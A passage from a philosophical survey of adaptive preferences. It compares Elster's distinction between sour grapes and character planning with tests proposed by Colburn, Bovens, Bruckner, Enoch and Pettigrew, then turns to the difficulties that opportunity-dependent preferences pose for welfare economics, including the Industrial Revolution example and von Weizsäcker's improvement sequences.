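Colburn quotes a further, less helpful remark of Elster's, that in adaptation "the source of the preference change is not in the person". But Marta's drive is as much a part of her as Owen's resolve is of him, and the closure is outside both of them. In the 1982 chapter, Elster himself distinguishes adaptation from manipulation by calling adaptation endogenous, meaning that it comes from within.

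### Desires that arise unnoticed

Colburn argues against the idea that a desire is suspect whenever it arises unconsciously. Hardly anyone makes themselves hungry on purpose, or cultivates a wish for sleep at the end of the day. If that idea were right, people would hardly ever eat or sleep autonomously, and most of their tastes would be suspect too.

This objection to Elster's definition is too quick, because adaptation also has to be a response to something being out of reach, and hunger at noon isn't. But the reply leaves it unclear what is wrong with adaptation. Arising unnoticed is harmless in the case of hunger, and responding to a limit is harmless in Owen's case, so a defender of Elster has to say that the two are harmful in combination. Yet the combination also seems harmless in some cases. For example, most children who want to fly lose the wish because they can't, and few of them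 decide to lose it.

It is also unclear what a planner has to be aware of. Owen knew what he was trying to do, but he couldn't have kept checking for an interest in history without hindering it. The woman who goes to the hypnotist is aware of even less. Colburn discusses a similar man who, after failing to change his preferences openly, asks an expert to change them covertly. Colburn still counts this as character planning because the man knowingly decided on it.

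That seems right, but it means that a planner needs to be aware only of the decision, and someone who is aware of deciding to change a desire intends to change it. Among the people in the table, awareness would then matter separately only for the pianist who notices that she is losing interest in music and lets it happen. She isn't planning anything, so a test that required awareness but not intention would wrongly count her as a planner.

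### The obedient wife

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a woman whose upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly prefers not to have such disobedient preferences. On Gerald Dworkin's account, she would exercise her autonomy if she judged her dislike of washing the dishes by her higher-order preferences and tried to change it. Friedman objected that the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her dislike and tried to get rid of her wish to be obedient.

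Colburn uses the case against Elster in two ways. First, her wish to have obedient desires might lead her to suppress her dislike without noticing. A higher-order preference would then have changed her desire without anyone planning it. Elster's description of character planning already excludes this version, since it requires an intended change as well as a higher-order preference.

Colburn's second use of the case is more damaging. Perhaps the woman wants to be obedient because a chauvinistic society offers so little to independent-minded women. In that case her higher-order preference is itself sour grapes. Whether this happens is a question for psychologists, but if planning just means changing one's desires to fit one's higher-order preferences, then nothing she does to her dislike of the dishes could count as adaptation. Requiring her to intend the change doesn't help. If she noticed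 her resentment at the sink, felt ashamed of it, and spent a year teaching herself to enjoy washing up, she would pass all three tests in the table.

Elster's best reply is that she, like the people addicted to will-power, has planned, but to serve a wish that isn't her own. To show this, he would ask how the wish arose, just as he asks about Marta's contempt for music. That could lead to further questions about any still higher preference she has, though in practice people have few of these.

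The reply is a good one, but if the wish behind a plan can itself be adaptive, we learn little about whether the resulting desire is autonomous from knowing that someone planned the change, until we have investigated the wish. Elster set addiction to will-power aside as unimportant, but upbringing that teaches people what they ought to want is much more common.

### The hungry shopper

Colburn also imagines the reverse, a conscious plan without a higher-order preference. A woman is perpetually and powerfully hungry, so she cultivates a liking for cheap food to get as much food as possible. Her hunger, a first-order desire, shapes her other first-order desires. Colburn thinks she is obviously planning, although there may still be something wrong with her situation.

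Elster's defender can dispute this description of the case. The woman who trains herself to like lentils has to want to like them, which is a preference about which preferences to have. She has it only because she wants more food, but Elster doesn't require a nobler motive. His planner changes his wants "so as to be able to fulfil a larger part of them", and Owen took up history partly because he was tired of being wretched.

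So the example probably fails as a counterexample, but it shows that a planner's higher-order preference need not come from values that guide her appetites. Here an appetite produces the preference, which then helps her get what she would have wanted anyway. A drive that relieves frustration could produce a higher-order preference in the same way. Still, unlike Marta, the hungry woman knows what she wants and is doing something to get it.

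Intention therefore works better as a test in these cases than awareness or a higher-order preference alone. It gives the expected result for everyone in the table, and anyone who sets out to change a desire also has a higher-order preference, at least in the thin sense in which the hungry woman has one. But a person can intend a change and be no freer for it, as may be true of the wife who teaches herself to enjoy washing up.

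### Getting rid of the desires that hurt

In *Making Do* (2000), David Zimmerman raises a related problem for Harry Frankfurt, who first proposed the hierarchical model of desires that accounts like Dworkin's draw on. Roughly, Frankfurt thinks that people act freely when they act on desires they wholeheartedly want to act on. It seems to follow that someone with hardly any options can liberate herself by coming to want whatever is left. Zimmerman accepts much of Frankfurt's theory but finds this consequence "morally repellent". He adds a weak condition about the person's history, which directs attention to *why* she is now trying to wholeheartedly endorse a desire.

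Colburn reports a similar worry from Zimmerman, who thinks that Elster can't distinguish character planning from *self-abnegation*, in which someone whose options have shrunk drastically sets out to eliminate the desires that make her unhappy. For example, a political prisoner might be serving a life sentence without letters or visits. Thinking about her daughter is unbearable, so over two years she trains herself not to want to see her. She understands her situation and acts on a wish about her own wishes, as Owen did. If Owen planned his character, so did she, yet most people would be much more troubled by what she did.

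Zimmerman denies that moral responsibility for acting on a preference depends simply on who changed it. We usually hold someone responsible if she built the preference herself, and usually don't if other people put it into her by conditioning or hypnosis without her consent. But sour grapes, which are in a sense a person's own doing, can still compromise her autonomy and her responsibility for what she does, and so can deliberately resigning oneself to oppression. If the prisoner's daughter were one day allowed to visit and the prisoner refused to see her, we would be slow to blame the prisoner. Zimmerman admits that it remains unclear what exactly separates the prisoner from someone who changes her preferences in line with her own values.

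Elster could reply that the prisoner plans badly, because she has only cut out wants and has not learned to value anything she still has. But this reply would exclude some of his main examples of planners, the Stoics and Buddhists, who also cut out many wants.

He would do better to say that she did plan, perhaps sensibly, and that the prison is what troubles us. The philosopher David Enoch gives a comparable case about consent. Someone who hands his wallet to a threatening robber, even enthusiastically, doesn't give the robber a right to it, and oppression doesn't become acceptable just because oppressed people sometimes consent to it. Likewise, the prisoner has managed to stop missing her daughter, but that doesn't excuse the people who keep them apart.

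This reply preserves Elster's classification but makes it less useful to an official. Elster wanted satisfaction from planned desires to count for more than satisfaction from adapted ones, but the prisoner's contentment, though planned, shouldn't count in favour of her imprisonment at all. If the ministry may take Owen's answer at face value, there must be a further reason, such as that he had a decent alternative and could have kept wanting the piano without being destroyed by it.

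### Telling oneself to grow up

Few people get over something through Stoic training. Breakey mentions people who tell themselves to grow up or to make the best of it, who burn their old photographs, or who summon the will to leave the house. He thinks they are consciously shaping their ends, though with far less effort than a Stoic, and he doesn't see why this shouldn't be enough for some degree of autonomy. In his view, awareness of the change varies continuously, from people who plan it meticulously to people who barely notice it, and most are somewhere in between.

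Suppose a man burns the photographs of his former wife. If he does it to stop himself wanting her back, and it works, he has planned a small change of character. If he does it in a rage and finds months later that he no longer thinks about her, he has changed his desires by accident. But he may not know which of these he is doing, and if asked that evening, he might give an unrelated reason, such as needing the drawer where he kept them.

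Elster can allow for such cases, since he speaks of changes in the "degree" of autonomy. A distinction can be useful even if it has borderline cases, as the distinction between day and night is. We can distinguish Marta's case from Owen's without deciding how to classify the man with the photographs.

Breakey's point matters more for how many preferences are suspect. He reads Elster as believing that people form the overwhelming majority of adaptive preferences without deliberate effort. If people often deliberately talk themselves out of a desire, then many who have stopped wanting what they can't have are at least partly responsible for the change. Researchers would have to ask people about this as it happens, because people looking back may remember a decision they never made or forget one they did.

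Forgetting can also make a change less deliberate as it goes on. Another former applicant might tell herself every morning for a month that concerts are boring, knowing that it is a trick to cheer herself up. A year later she finds concerts boring and has forgotten the trick. She meant to change, so by the test of intention she planned her character, yet she now talks about music exactly as Marta does. A defender of the test could compare her with a man who gets drunk on purpose and is then responsible for what he does while drunk. That comparison supports holding her responsible for her contempt, but it doesn't show that the contempt reflects anything she thinks about music.

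### Adapting sensibly without a plan

All these cases concern people who planned to change their desires and may not have become more autonomous. Tore Sandven claims in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* that people can adapt and still be autonomous and rational, which suggests looking at people who adapt without planning. Elster objects only to unplanned adjustment, so the disagreement is about whether such adjustment can be rational.

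It seems that a merely caused change in desire can be autonomous. Suppose a woman who won races for her county at twenty wants, at fifty, to finish the local ten kilometres in under an hour. She never decided to lower her ambitions, and she didn't suffer over them. If asked why she no longer wants the county title, she gives her age as the reason. It would be odd to call this a failure of autonomy, and a woman of fifty who still badly wanted to win the title might well be less rational than she is.

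Elster could reply that the runner hasn't adapted in his sense, because she had no painful frustration that a drive could relieve. She had a good reason to want something else and responded to it. But then there are at least three ways of coming to want what one can get: giving way to a drive, carrying out a plan, and responding to a good reason, as the runner did.

Elster's own comparison between desires and beliefs supports the same conclusion. In a phrase that Colburn quotes, he says autonomy is "for desires what judgment is for belief". People with good judgement don't plan their beliefs. They see rain and believe that it is raining. A belief that someone set out to acquire, like that of Pascal's convert, is if anything more suspect than an unplanned one. If desires are like beliefs in this respect, the lack of a plan can't be what is wrong with Marta's contempt for music. The runner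 had no plan either, but she can say what changed her mind and still want what she now wants. Marta would have to say that she finds music shallow because the academy closed, and it is doubtful that she could say that and still find it shallow.

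## Other ways to draw the line: coherence, hidden causes and reflective endorsement

If the lack of a plan isn't what is wrong with Marta's contempt for music, a critic of adaptation needs another way to distinguish her from Owen. Philosophers since Elster have looked at whether a person's preferences fit her reasons, whether she could know why she has them and still keep them, and whether she would endorse them on reflection.

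### Preferences that fit one's reasons

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent structure of preferences and that sour grapes does not. In Colburn's summary, someone with sour grapes changes her mind about one thing without thinking about what makes things of that kind worth wanting, while a typical character planner also adjusts her reasons for preferring some things to others.

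Suppose Marta judges careers by how interesting they are and how well they pay, giving interest 70 per cent of the weight. After the closure, her ratings and weights stay the same, but her ranking changes.

| Career | Interest | Pay | Weighted total | Her ranking after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | Third |
| Actor | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | First |
| Office worker | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | Second |

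She used to rank the three in the order of their totals. Now she puts the piano last, and her own reasons can't explain why. Changing the weights she gives to pay and interest wouldn't explain it either, because the piano pays as well as acting and interests her more, so it should rank above acting as long as interest counts at all. She could complain that pianists only perform other people's work, but so do most actors. To be coherent, she would have to turn against acting too, or find a fault in the piano that acting doesn't share.

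Owen's change has affected more of his other preferences. He has found things in history that interest him, and for the same reasons he now likes old maps and would rather spend a rainy Sunday in an archive than at the cinema. He rates the piano as highly as ever, but he rates teaching history higher and can explain why.

Phaedrus's fox is a less straightforward case. He has never liked sour grapes and thinks these are sour, so his preferences are coherent. But his beliefs are incoherent if he judges ripeness by colour on every vine except the one he can't reach.

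According to Colburn, David Zimmerman objects that Bovens is wrong to look at the content of a person's preferences and so overlooks some important kinds of sour grapes. One of Zimmerman's foxes persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. He no longer makes an exception of one bunch, but only because his self-deception has spread. Marta's preferences would likewise fit together again if she came to despise acting, dance and everything else that people do on a stage, but she would have lost more because of the closure.

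The obedient wife is a worse problem for Bovens, because the more thoroughly her family trained her, the more easily she passes the test. Her preferences don't fit together if she has stopped minding the washing-up but hates every other chore, whereas they do if her upbringing taught her to like all the chores and to think that a good wife should. Some planners fail the test, such as a pianist who has a hypnotist remove only her longing for music, because she no longer wants what she still thinks is most worth wanting.

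*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) repairs the criterion by asking why a person's reasons changed. In its example, a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior, but then cannot buy the more efficient car. The driver may have a good reason to settle for the more elegant car, but not to think that fuel efficiency matters less, because the commute is just as long. Likewise, nothing about acting changed when the academy closed its classes, so Marta had no reason to think worse of it. Owen meets the criterion because the closure led him to give up a career without lowering his opinion of music.

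The article is partly a reply to Dale Dorsey, who had argued that what is wrong with troubling adaptive preferences is never that they are adaptive. The reply identifies a mistake that people make only when they adapt, though not everyone who adapts makes it. But the criterion now depends on how someone's preferences changed, so an observer can no longer apply it by checking whether the person's present preferences fit together. It also doesn't cover tastes that rest on no reasons. A fox who goes off grapes, as people go off coffee, has made no mistake in reasoning. In his later work, Bovens finds wilful changes of taste much more innocent than wilful changes of belief, which look to him like self-deception.

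### Causes that have to stay hidden

Colburn thinks Elster went wrong by not saying what autonomy is. Colburn defines autonomous people as those who decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. People decide for themselves to the extent that they meet two conditions.

- *Endorsement.* If she reflected on which values to pursue in her life, she would judge some of them to be valuable.
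- *Independence.* Her reflection is free, or would be free, from factors that limit how far she is deciding for herself.

Neither condition requires her to actually reflect. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without weighing it against a concert career. She knew the alternatives and might have explained her choice if someone had asked, and he counts that as endorsement.

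The second condition is vague because everyone's reflection is open to some influence. Colburn makes it more definite by singling out *covert influence*. A cause of a preference is covert if it would not explain the preference unless it were hidden from the person. Any preference explained by a covert cause lacks independence, but Colburn leaves open whether all other preferences are independent.

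Colburn's main example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval people want ice cream and think they want it for its own merits. If the manager told them about the advertisements, some might disown the desire and feel it as an unwelcome craving. Others might say they have good reasons to want ice cream anyway, and Colburn thinks the explanation of their desire would then have changed, because the advertisements alone explain it only while the audience doesn't know about them.

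It matters that the cause *has* to be hidden to work. Few people know which hormones make them hungry at noon, but learning about these hormones wouldn't stop them from having this effect. The cinema's method, however, depends on ignorance. Colburn connects this with the authority people usually have in explaining themselves. If a harpist says that she plays because playing well is worthwhile, an outsider will give the same reason when explaining her commitment. But if a cult has brainwashed her, the outsider will set aside her story of having seen the light.

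The fox fails this test, since he could hardly go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realised he thinks so only because he can't reach them. Marta fails if she would likewise lose her contempt for music once she realised why she felt it. Owen, by contrast, has known from the start why he took up history.

Whether the obedient wife is autonomous depends on her wish to be obedient. If that wish is itself sour grapes, and she would lose it if she understood why she has it, then it has a covert explanation. So does any desire she forms because of it, even deliberately. Colburn can therefore say that she planned the change in her feelings about the dishes and still lacks autonomy.

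### Knowing why one went off it

Colburn holds that adaptation is always covert. Suppose Marta's sister points out that Marta never called music shallow until the academy closed its classes. If Marta is mortified and finds that her contempt has gone, Colburn is right about her. But she might answer, "I know why I went off it, and I am still off it." Music has left her cold since she lost her chance of a place, though she doesn't claim that it is worthless, and knowing why her feelings changed doesn't bring the old ones back.

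The closure still explains her indifference, but it is no longer hidden from her, so it isn't a covert influence. If she would have given the same answer at any time since the closure, it was never covert. Yet she didn't notice the change as it happened, so she meets all of Elster's conditions for adaptation and still passes Colburn's test.

Such people may not be rare. Bovens imagines a collector who has unwittingly bought a forged Alma-Tadema and reconciles himself to it by enjoying the thought that he owns one of the most famous forgeries of the Victorian age. He can admit that he sees it this way because he is stuck with it, and still enjoy the painting. But Bovens also says that people who manage their own minds like this may vehemently deny it when someone points it out, and Colburn's account better fits those who do.

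Colburn could reply that adaptation is unconscious by definition, so anyone who discovers the cause has stopped adapting. But that would show only that she didn't know the cause, and he needs to show that she couldn't have known it. His argument about the fox is better, but it relies on the fox having a *belief*, which is hard to keep once one knows that it rests on no evidence. Tastes don't need evidence, and people happily keep tastes that they know have silly causes. So the criterion fits the fox in the fable, who is mistaken about the grapes, better than it fits the changed desires that Elster had in mind.

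In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) says Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with covertly influenced preferences. He suspects that Colburn confuses the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it, and ignores the difference between what first produced a preference and what sustains it now.

To see why the second difference matters, suppose Marta responds to her sister by insisting that the forty pieces really are tedious. The closure turned her against music, and learning this can't change it. If Colburn means the original cause, the closure still explains her contempt after she finds out, so the explanation didn't have to be hidden. If he means what sustains her contempt now, she can make that contempt independent of the closure by hearing the truth and thinking of other complaints.

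A referee pointed out to Bruckner that people can adapt their preferences to their options without any covert influence. Bruckner suggests reading Colburn charitably, as explaining what is wrong only with those adapted preferences that are defective. On this reading, the preference of the pianist who knows why she stopped liking music would not count as defective. That seems fair to her, but it gives up Elster's claim that sour grapes always undermines autonomy.

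### Endorsement on reflection

On Bruckner's own 2009 proposal, as Breakey reports it, an adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, which means identifying with the preference and with her reasons for holding it. Even a preference with a disreputable origin can qualify, because she need not have acquired it autonomously if she could have "autonomously retained" it.

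Breakey's example of Amy makes this attractive. Her parents hoped to make a fortune from her tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and still loves the game, and being forbidden to play would be a real loss to her. Breakey uses the example to argue that a preference can deserve respect even if it isn't autonomous. Bruckner's test gives a reason to respect Amy's preference, since she can deplore what her parents did and still stand by her love of tennis.

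Breakey expects most people to endorse having given up a hopeless desire, because most people count their own happiness among their goals. He makes an exception for people who were mistaken about what would make them happy. Epictetus describes girls who see that men value them only for pleasure, and so put all their hopes in adorning themselves. If they knew what other kinds of happiness were open to them, they might not endorse those hopes.

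Owen would endorse his love of history, and the fox would presumably withdraw his opinion of the grapes. Whether Marta would endorse her low opinion of music depends on what she examines. If she asks only whether music is shallow, she will say yes with conviction. In a note to his reply to Colburn, Bruckner says he would now be more explicit that people must reflect on how a preference arose as well as on its content. Marta may hesitate if she is asked whether she is happy to think badly of music because some classes closed.

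This brings Bruckner closer to Colburn, who seems to him sympathetic to adding a condition about whether the person would repudiate the preference. They still disagree about a woman in the cinema who would not mind learning about the advertisements and would buy her ice cream anyway. On Colburn's account, her desire lacked independence until she found out. Bruckner can say that nothing was ever wrong with it, because she would have endorsed it all along.

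However, whatever changed a person's preference may also have changed the standards by which she would judge it. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man in a deeply religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women because no others are open to him. The community also restricts what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on up the hierarchy, until he would endorse his preference at every level. The obedient wife may be like him. If she thinks that girls ought to learn obedience, she will still endorse her wish to obey after considering how it arose.

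The test could instead be what she would endorse after a year among couples who share the chores, but this might be no more neutral. By then she might have adapted to their customs, just as she may have adapted to the old ones.

A defender of Bruckner can reply that the test is about rationality, and that the wife has a reason to do what she wants and approves of wanting even if her upbringing was unjust. Costella similarly complains in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences* that philosophers confuse whether an adapted preference is rational with whether it contributes to the person's well-being, and she doubts that autonomy is a satisfactory test of rationality. The reply is a good defense of the test, but a test of rationality alone doesn't settle Elster's question of whose contentment should count when an official decides what to provide.

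### Injustice and attention

More recent proposals look outside the person or at the details of how the preference formed. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that a preference is not autonomous if injustice that violates the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. He means this as a sufficient condition for lacking autonomy, so a preference that injustice did not shape may still lack autonomy for another reason.

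The obedient wife fails this test if her upbringing wronged her, however content she is. It is harder to distinguish Marta from Owen this way. If the closure violated nobody's rights, Enoch's condition gives no reason to doubt the autonomy of either. If it did violate their rights, injustice helped to cause both Marta's contempt for music and Owen's love of history. To distinguish them, Enoch would have to say that it did so in the appropriate way only in her case.

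Pettigrew objects that oppression can produce autonomous preferences. In his example, a gay man who prides himself on solving his own problems can't stop the attacks and police intimidation he faces in a homophobic society, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them more than acting alone, and this work gives his life much of its meaning. Oppression caused him to adapt to what was possible, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

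Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. Suppose a society offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and both sexes come to want, in moderation, what they get. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive.

In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew asks when people who formed their preferences under unjust pressure can give effective consent, and proposes that it depends on the exact mechanism that formed them. Someone who became self-denying because her family punished her for wanting things had little room to decide whether to be like that. Holt, by contrast, never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. Looking after the child changes how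 Holt sees parenthood, and imaginative games that once seemed dull become a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from attention to its object.

This also plausibly explains how the pianists differ. Owen looked at history because of the closure, but the closure didn't determine what he would find, and two years of lessons changed his mind. Marta, by contrast, changed her mind about music without discovering anything about it.

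But attention can be one-sided. Breakey's habitual disparager thinks about music a good deal but notices only its defects. A wife whose family praises washing-up as a labour of love may attend to it closely and come to see it as one. Pettigrew says that people also need resources for making up their own minds, such as access to alternative ways of thinking. The wife may lack these resources, though it is a further question how much access is enough.

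In the table, a "yes" counts in the preference's favour. Bruckner's column assumes that the person considers how the preference arose, and Pettigrew's extends his idea beyond consent and unjust pressure. The last row covers the prisoner serving a life sentence who trained herself not to want to see her daughter. Owen passes every test, so his case can't help us choose between them.

| Case | Planned? (Elster) | Coherent? (Bovens) | Free of covert influence? (Colburn) | Endorsed on reflection? (Bruckner) | Formed by attention to the object? (Pettigrew) |
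|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox who decides that the grapes are unripe | No | No, if he trusts the same colour on other vines | No | No | No |
| Marta, who finds music shallow | No | No, unless she goes off similar things too | No, if knowing the cause would end her contempt | Probably not | No |
| A pianist who knows why she went off music and is still off it | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if she is content with the change | No |
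| Owen, who made himself care about history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The wife who taught herself to enjoy washing up | Yes | Yes, if her upbringing was thorough | Only if her wish to obey would survive knowing its cause | Yes, if she approves of her upbringing | Perhaps, if she knew of other ways to live |
| The prisoner who no longer wants to see her daughter | Yes | No, if she still thinks a mother should want to | Yes | Doubtful | No |

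## Preferences that depend on the options: the difficulty for welfare economics

An economist advising the ministry might never meet Marta or Owen to ask how they came to want what they want. She would have to rely on records of which courses and jobs were open to people and which they took. Welfare economists traditionally infer people's preferences from such records, which works only if the preferences stay the same when the options change. But a new option can change which of two things people pick even when they still care about the same things, and years without an option can change what they care about.

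### The polite guest

If a person's ranking of options varies with the set on offer, we need a separate ranking for each set. Let P₁ be her preferences when the set S₁ is on offer, and P₂ her preferences when S₂ is on offer. Her preferences are *menu-dependent* if S₁ and S₂ both contain two options x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

People with such preferences may break a rule called *contraction consistency*. If a person picks x from a set, the rule requires her to pick x from any smaller set that still contains x, much as the fastest runner in a school must also be the fastest in her class. Amartya Sen's examples show how ordinary it is to break this rule. A guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one, because he doesn't want to take the last one. At tea he picks the medium slice of cake from a small, a medium and a large one, but picks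 the small slice when the large one has gone.

The guest's values are stable. He likes apples, likes cake, and won't take the last or the largest of anything. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

One reply is that the examples don't describe the options fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so the guest never faced the same pair of options twice, and a single ranking of fully described acts fits all his choices. This keeps the rule intact, but an economist who can redescribe options freely can make any choices consistent. To decide which redescriptions to allow, she has to know that the guest cares about manners, which she can't learn from the rule.

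A menu can also give people information. In an example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders salmon when a restaurant offers salmon or steak, but steak when the menu also lists frogs' legs, because a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can probably cook a steak.

Marta's preferences are *opportunity-dependent*, which means that what was feasible for her helped to form her ranking. The guest will happily eat the last apple at home, whereas Marta has a low opinion of music wherever she is. Her ranking covers options both inside and outside the set she has lived with, and it must be indexed to that set rather than to the one in front of her. Elster's tentative condition for autonomy, that no strict preference should reverse when the feasible set changes, concerns rankings like hers. Applying it to the guest would be a mistake, because it would treat his good manners as a lack of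 autonomy.

### Choices that look the same

The guest's choices violate contraction consistency, but the fox's do not. Suppose three women all initially rank the piano (P) above teaching history (H), and history above office work (O). The first never adapts to the closure and goes on longing for the piano. The second adapts, but her old tastes return as soon as the piano is available again. The third adapts permanently.

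| | P, H and O open | Closure: H and O open | Reopening: P, H and O open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | Ranks P, H, O and picks P | Ranks P, H, O and picks H | Ranks P, H, O and picks P |
| Adapts, then resets | Ranks P, H, O and picks P | Ranks H, O, P and picks H | Ranks P, H, O and picks P |
| Adapts for good | Ranks P, H, O and picks P | Ranks H, O, P and picks H | Ranks H, O, P and picks H |

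The first two women make the same choices throughout. This happens whenever adaptation only lowers the ranking of options outside the feasible set. The feasible options keep their order, so the person picks what she would have picked if she had never adapted. An economist can explain everything the second woman does by giving her the fixed ranking P, H, O. Reopening the classes doesn't help the economist detect the adaptation, because the adaptation then ends.

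Only the third woman's choices show a change, since she now picks H from a set from which she once picked P. But Owen's choices would show the same change, and so would those of a woman who had since found out that she hated performing. *Three analyses of sour grapes* treats adaptation as part of theorists' wider problem of relating the decisions people make in different situations.

Real adaptation may be easier to spot, because it may also change a person's preferences among the options that remain feasible. Marta also gave up concerts and chamber groups that were still open to her, and a long enough record of her choices would show this. In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Elster suggests that one might detect people who tend to adapt by looking for preferences that vary systematically with their options. He thinks this would be a crude guide at best, because the same person may adapt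 at one time and not at another.

Choices also reveal little about how a person ranks the options she passes over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who prefers A to four other things need not decide how those four compare. At twenty, Marta may never have compared teaching with office work, and if so, she had no earlier ranking of the two for the closure to preserve or change.

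The economist might compare towns with and without an academy, but people partly choose where to live. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) works out what one can still infer when people partly choose which menu of options they face. Suppose 5 per cent of young people live where the classes are open, and 90 per cent of these choose the piano. That is 4.5 per cent of all young people. Any of the other 95 per cent might have preferred the piano too, so the share who would choose it if they could is between 4.5 and 99.5 per cent. If 95 per cent lived where the classes are open, and 90 per cent of them still chose the piano, the range would be only 85.5 to 90.5 per cent. But this reasoning assumes that each person's preference would be the same whichever menu she got, which isn't true of people with sour grapes.

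The obvious remedy is to ask people what they prefer. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) says that hypothetical questions have a huge advantage because they can cover choices nature does not offer. If the economist asked the three women during the closure how they ranked the piano, the first would put it at the top and the other two at the bottom. Sincere answers would be real progress, but they would not distinguish the woman who will apply on the day the classes reopen from the one who never will, or show why either had lost interest in the piano.

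### Whether the Industrial Revolution was a good thing

Elster tests utilitarianism on the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Historians who ask how it affected people's welfare between 1750 and 1850 look at wages, mortality, illness and employment. Elster thinks they should also ask about wants, which may have grown faster than people's ability to satisfy them. He compares pre-industrial life (x), industrial life as it came about (y), and a possible society in which industry brought more benefits or spread them more widely (z). He says only which totals of satisfaction are larger, so the figures below are illustrative.

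| | By pre-industrial tastes | By industrial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| x: village life | 10 | 4 |
| y: industrial life | 6 | 8 |
| z: industrial life with more benefits | 7 | 12 |

An ordinal utilitarian has only rankings, so he cannot decide between x and y when villagers prefer x and industrial workers prefer y. A cardinal utilitarian can compare amounts of satisfaction. Villagers get 10 in the village and workers get 8 in the mill town, so by his standard Britain should not have industrialized.

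Elster finds this unacceptable. The workers are less satisfied because they have begun to want z, which he sees as a release from adaptation. He denies that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy, and he agrees with Engels that the old village life, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings". But the workers' opinion of the village may be sour grapes, even if their wish for z is not. They rate village life at 4, while the people who lived it rated it at 10, and most of the workers cannot go back.

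Elster admits another gap in his argument. The workers may have been frustrated because they expected too much. He suspects that once social mobility passes a certain threshold, people expect far more of it than there is. A utilitarian could then ignore much of the frustration because it rests on a mistake, as with Stouffer's soldiers. Elster answers that even a modest chance of getting ahead may make people acutely dissatisfied when they judge it correctly, but he is not fully confident of this.

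The conflict between the two kinds of utilitarian continues. Marginal Revolution's *Does the conflict between cardinal utility and ordinal preferences just keep on getting worse?* (2025) suggests that people may satisfy more and more preferences while moving further from what would make them happiest. Its example is someone who keeps checking her phone, perhaps a mother who wants to know that her daughter is safely home. She gets the information she wants, but it may not make her any happier.

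Elster's workers still want something they lack. If they had adapted completely, they would rate y highest, just as villagers rate x highest, and people living in z would presumably rate z highest. Everybody would then have what they most wanted under each arrangement, so a count of satisfied wants would produce a three-way tie. This is the first of the two problems Holton identified in his preface to Elster's book. Elster accepts that a theory may rank several policies as equally good, but only if the tie reflects something about the policies, and this tie would reflect only how easily people adjust.

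### Improvements that don't go in circles

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He argues that one might still use the rod if one knew how its length varied.

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) assumes that preferences favour the status quo. People with adaptive preferences, in his sense, value their actual situation more highly, compared with an alternative, than they would if they lived in the alternative. This definition is broader than Elster's because it covers habit and sweet lemons as well as sour grapes, and it does not mention frustration or awareness.

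Von Weizsäcker compares two ways of life indirectly, by asking whether a person could get from one to the other through a series of improvements, each judged by the tastes she has when she makes it. Suppose that moving the whole way from village to industrial life is worth 20 on its merits, and moving halfway is worth 10. People also dislike unfamiliar things, which reduces the value of each step by 30 times the square of the distance moved.

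| Step | Gain on the merits | Cost of unfamiliarity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the way at once | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| The first half | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| The second half, once the first is familiar | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Halfway back | −10 | 7.5 | −17.5 |

Villagers would refuse the whole move but accept each half of it, and they would never accept a step back. Unfamiliarity never counts in favour of a step, so people accept only steps that would be improvements even if unfamiliarity were ignored, and no series of such steps can end where it began. Clara, by contrast, always preferred whichever home she wasn't living in, so she could keep moving back and forth for ever. Von Weizsäcker proves a more general version of this result for any number of goods, under certain technical conditions. He shows that one can then rank all combinations of goods by whether a person could get from one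 to another through steps she would accept, almost as if her preferences were fixed.

This can give the ordinal utilitarian an answer about the Industrial Revolution. Industrial life ranks above village life if people could have moved from the village to industry by steps they would have welcomed one at a time. The ranking can hold even if most people actually got there by a route they hated, such as losing their common land in a week.

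The ranking also leaves out how satisfied people end up, because von Weizsäcker does not compare utility across different tastes. He relies on an "improvement axiom", which holds that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know that their tastes will change. But a villager who foresaw her satisfaction falling from 10 to 8 might reasonably prefer to stay where she is. Von Weizsäcker also takes the success of Western society over the last few centuries as "proof" that preferences are adaptive, but this will not persuade anyone who is asking whether the Industrial Revolution was a success.

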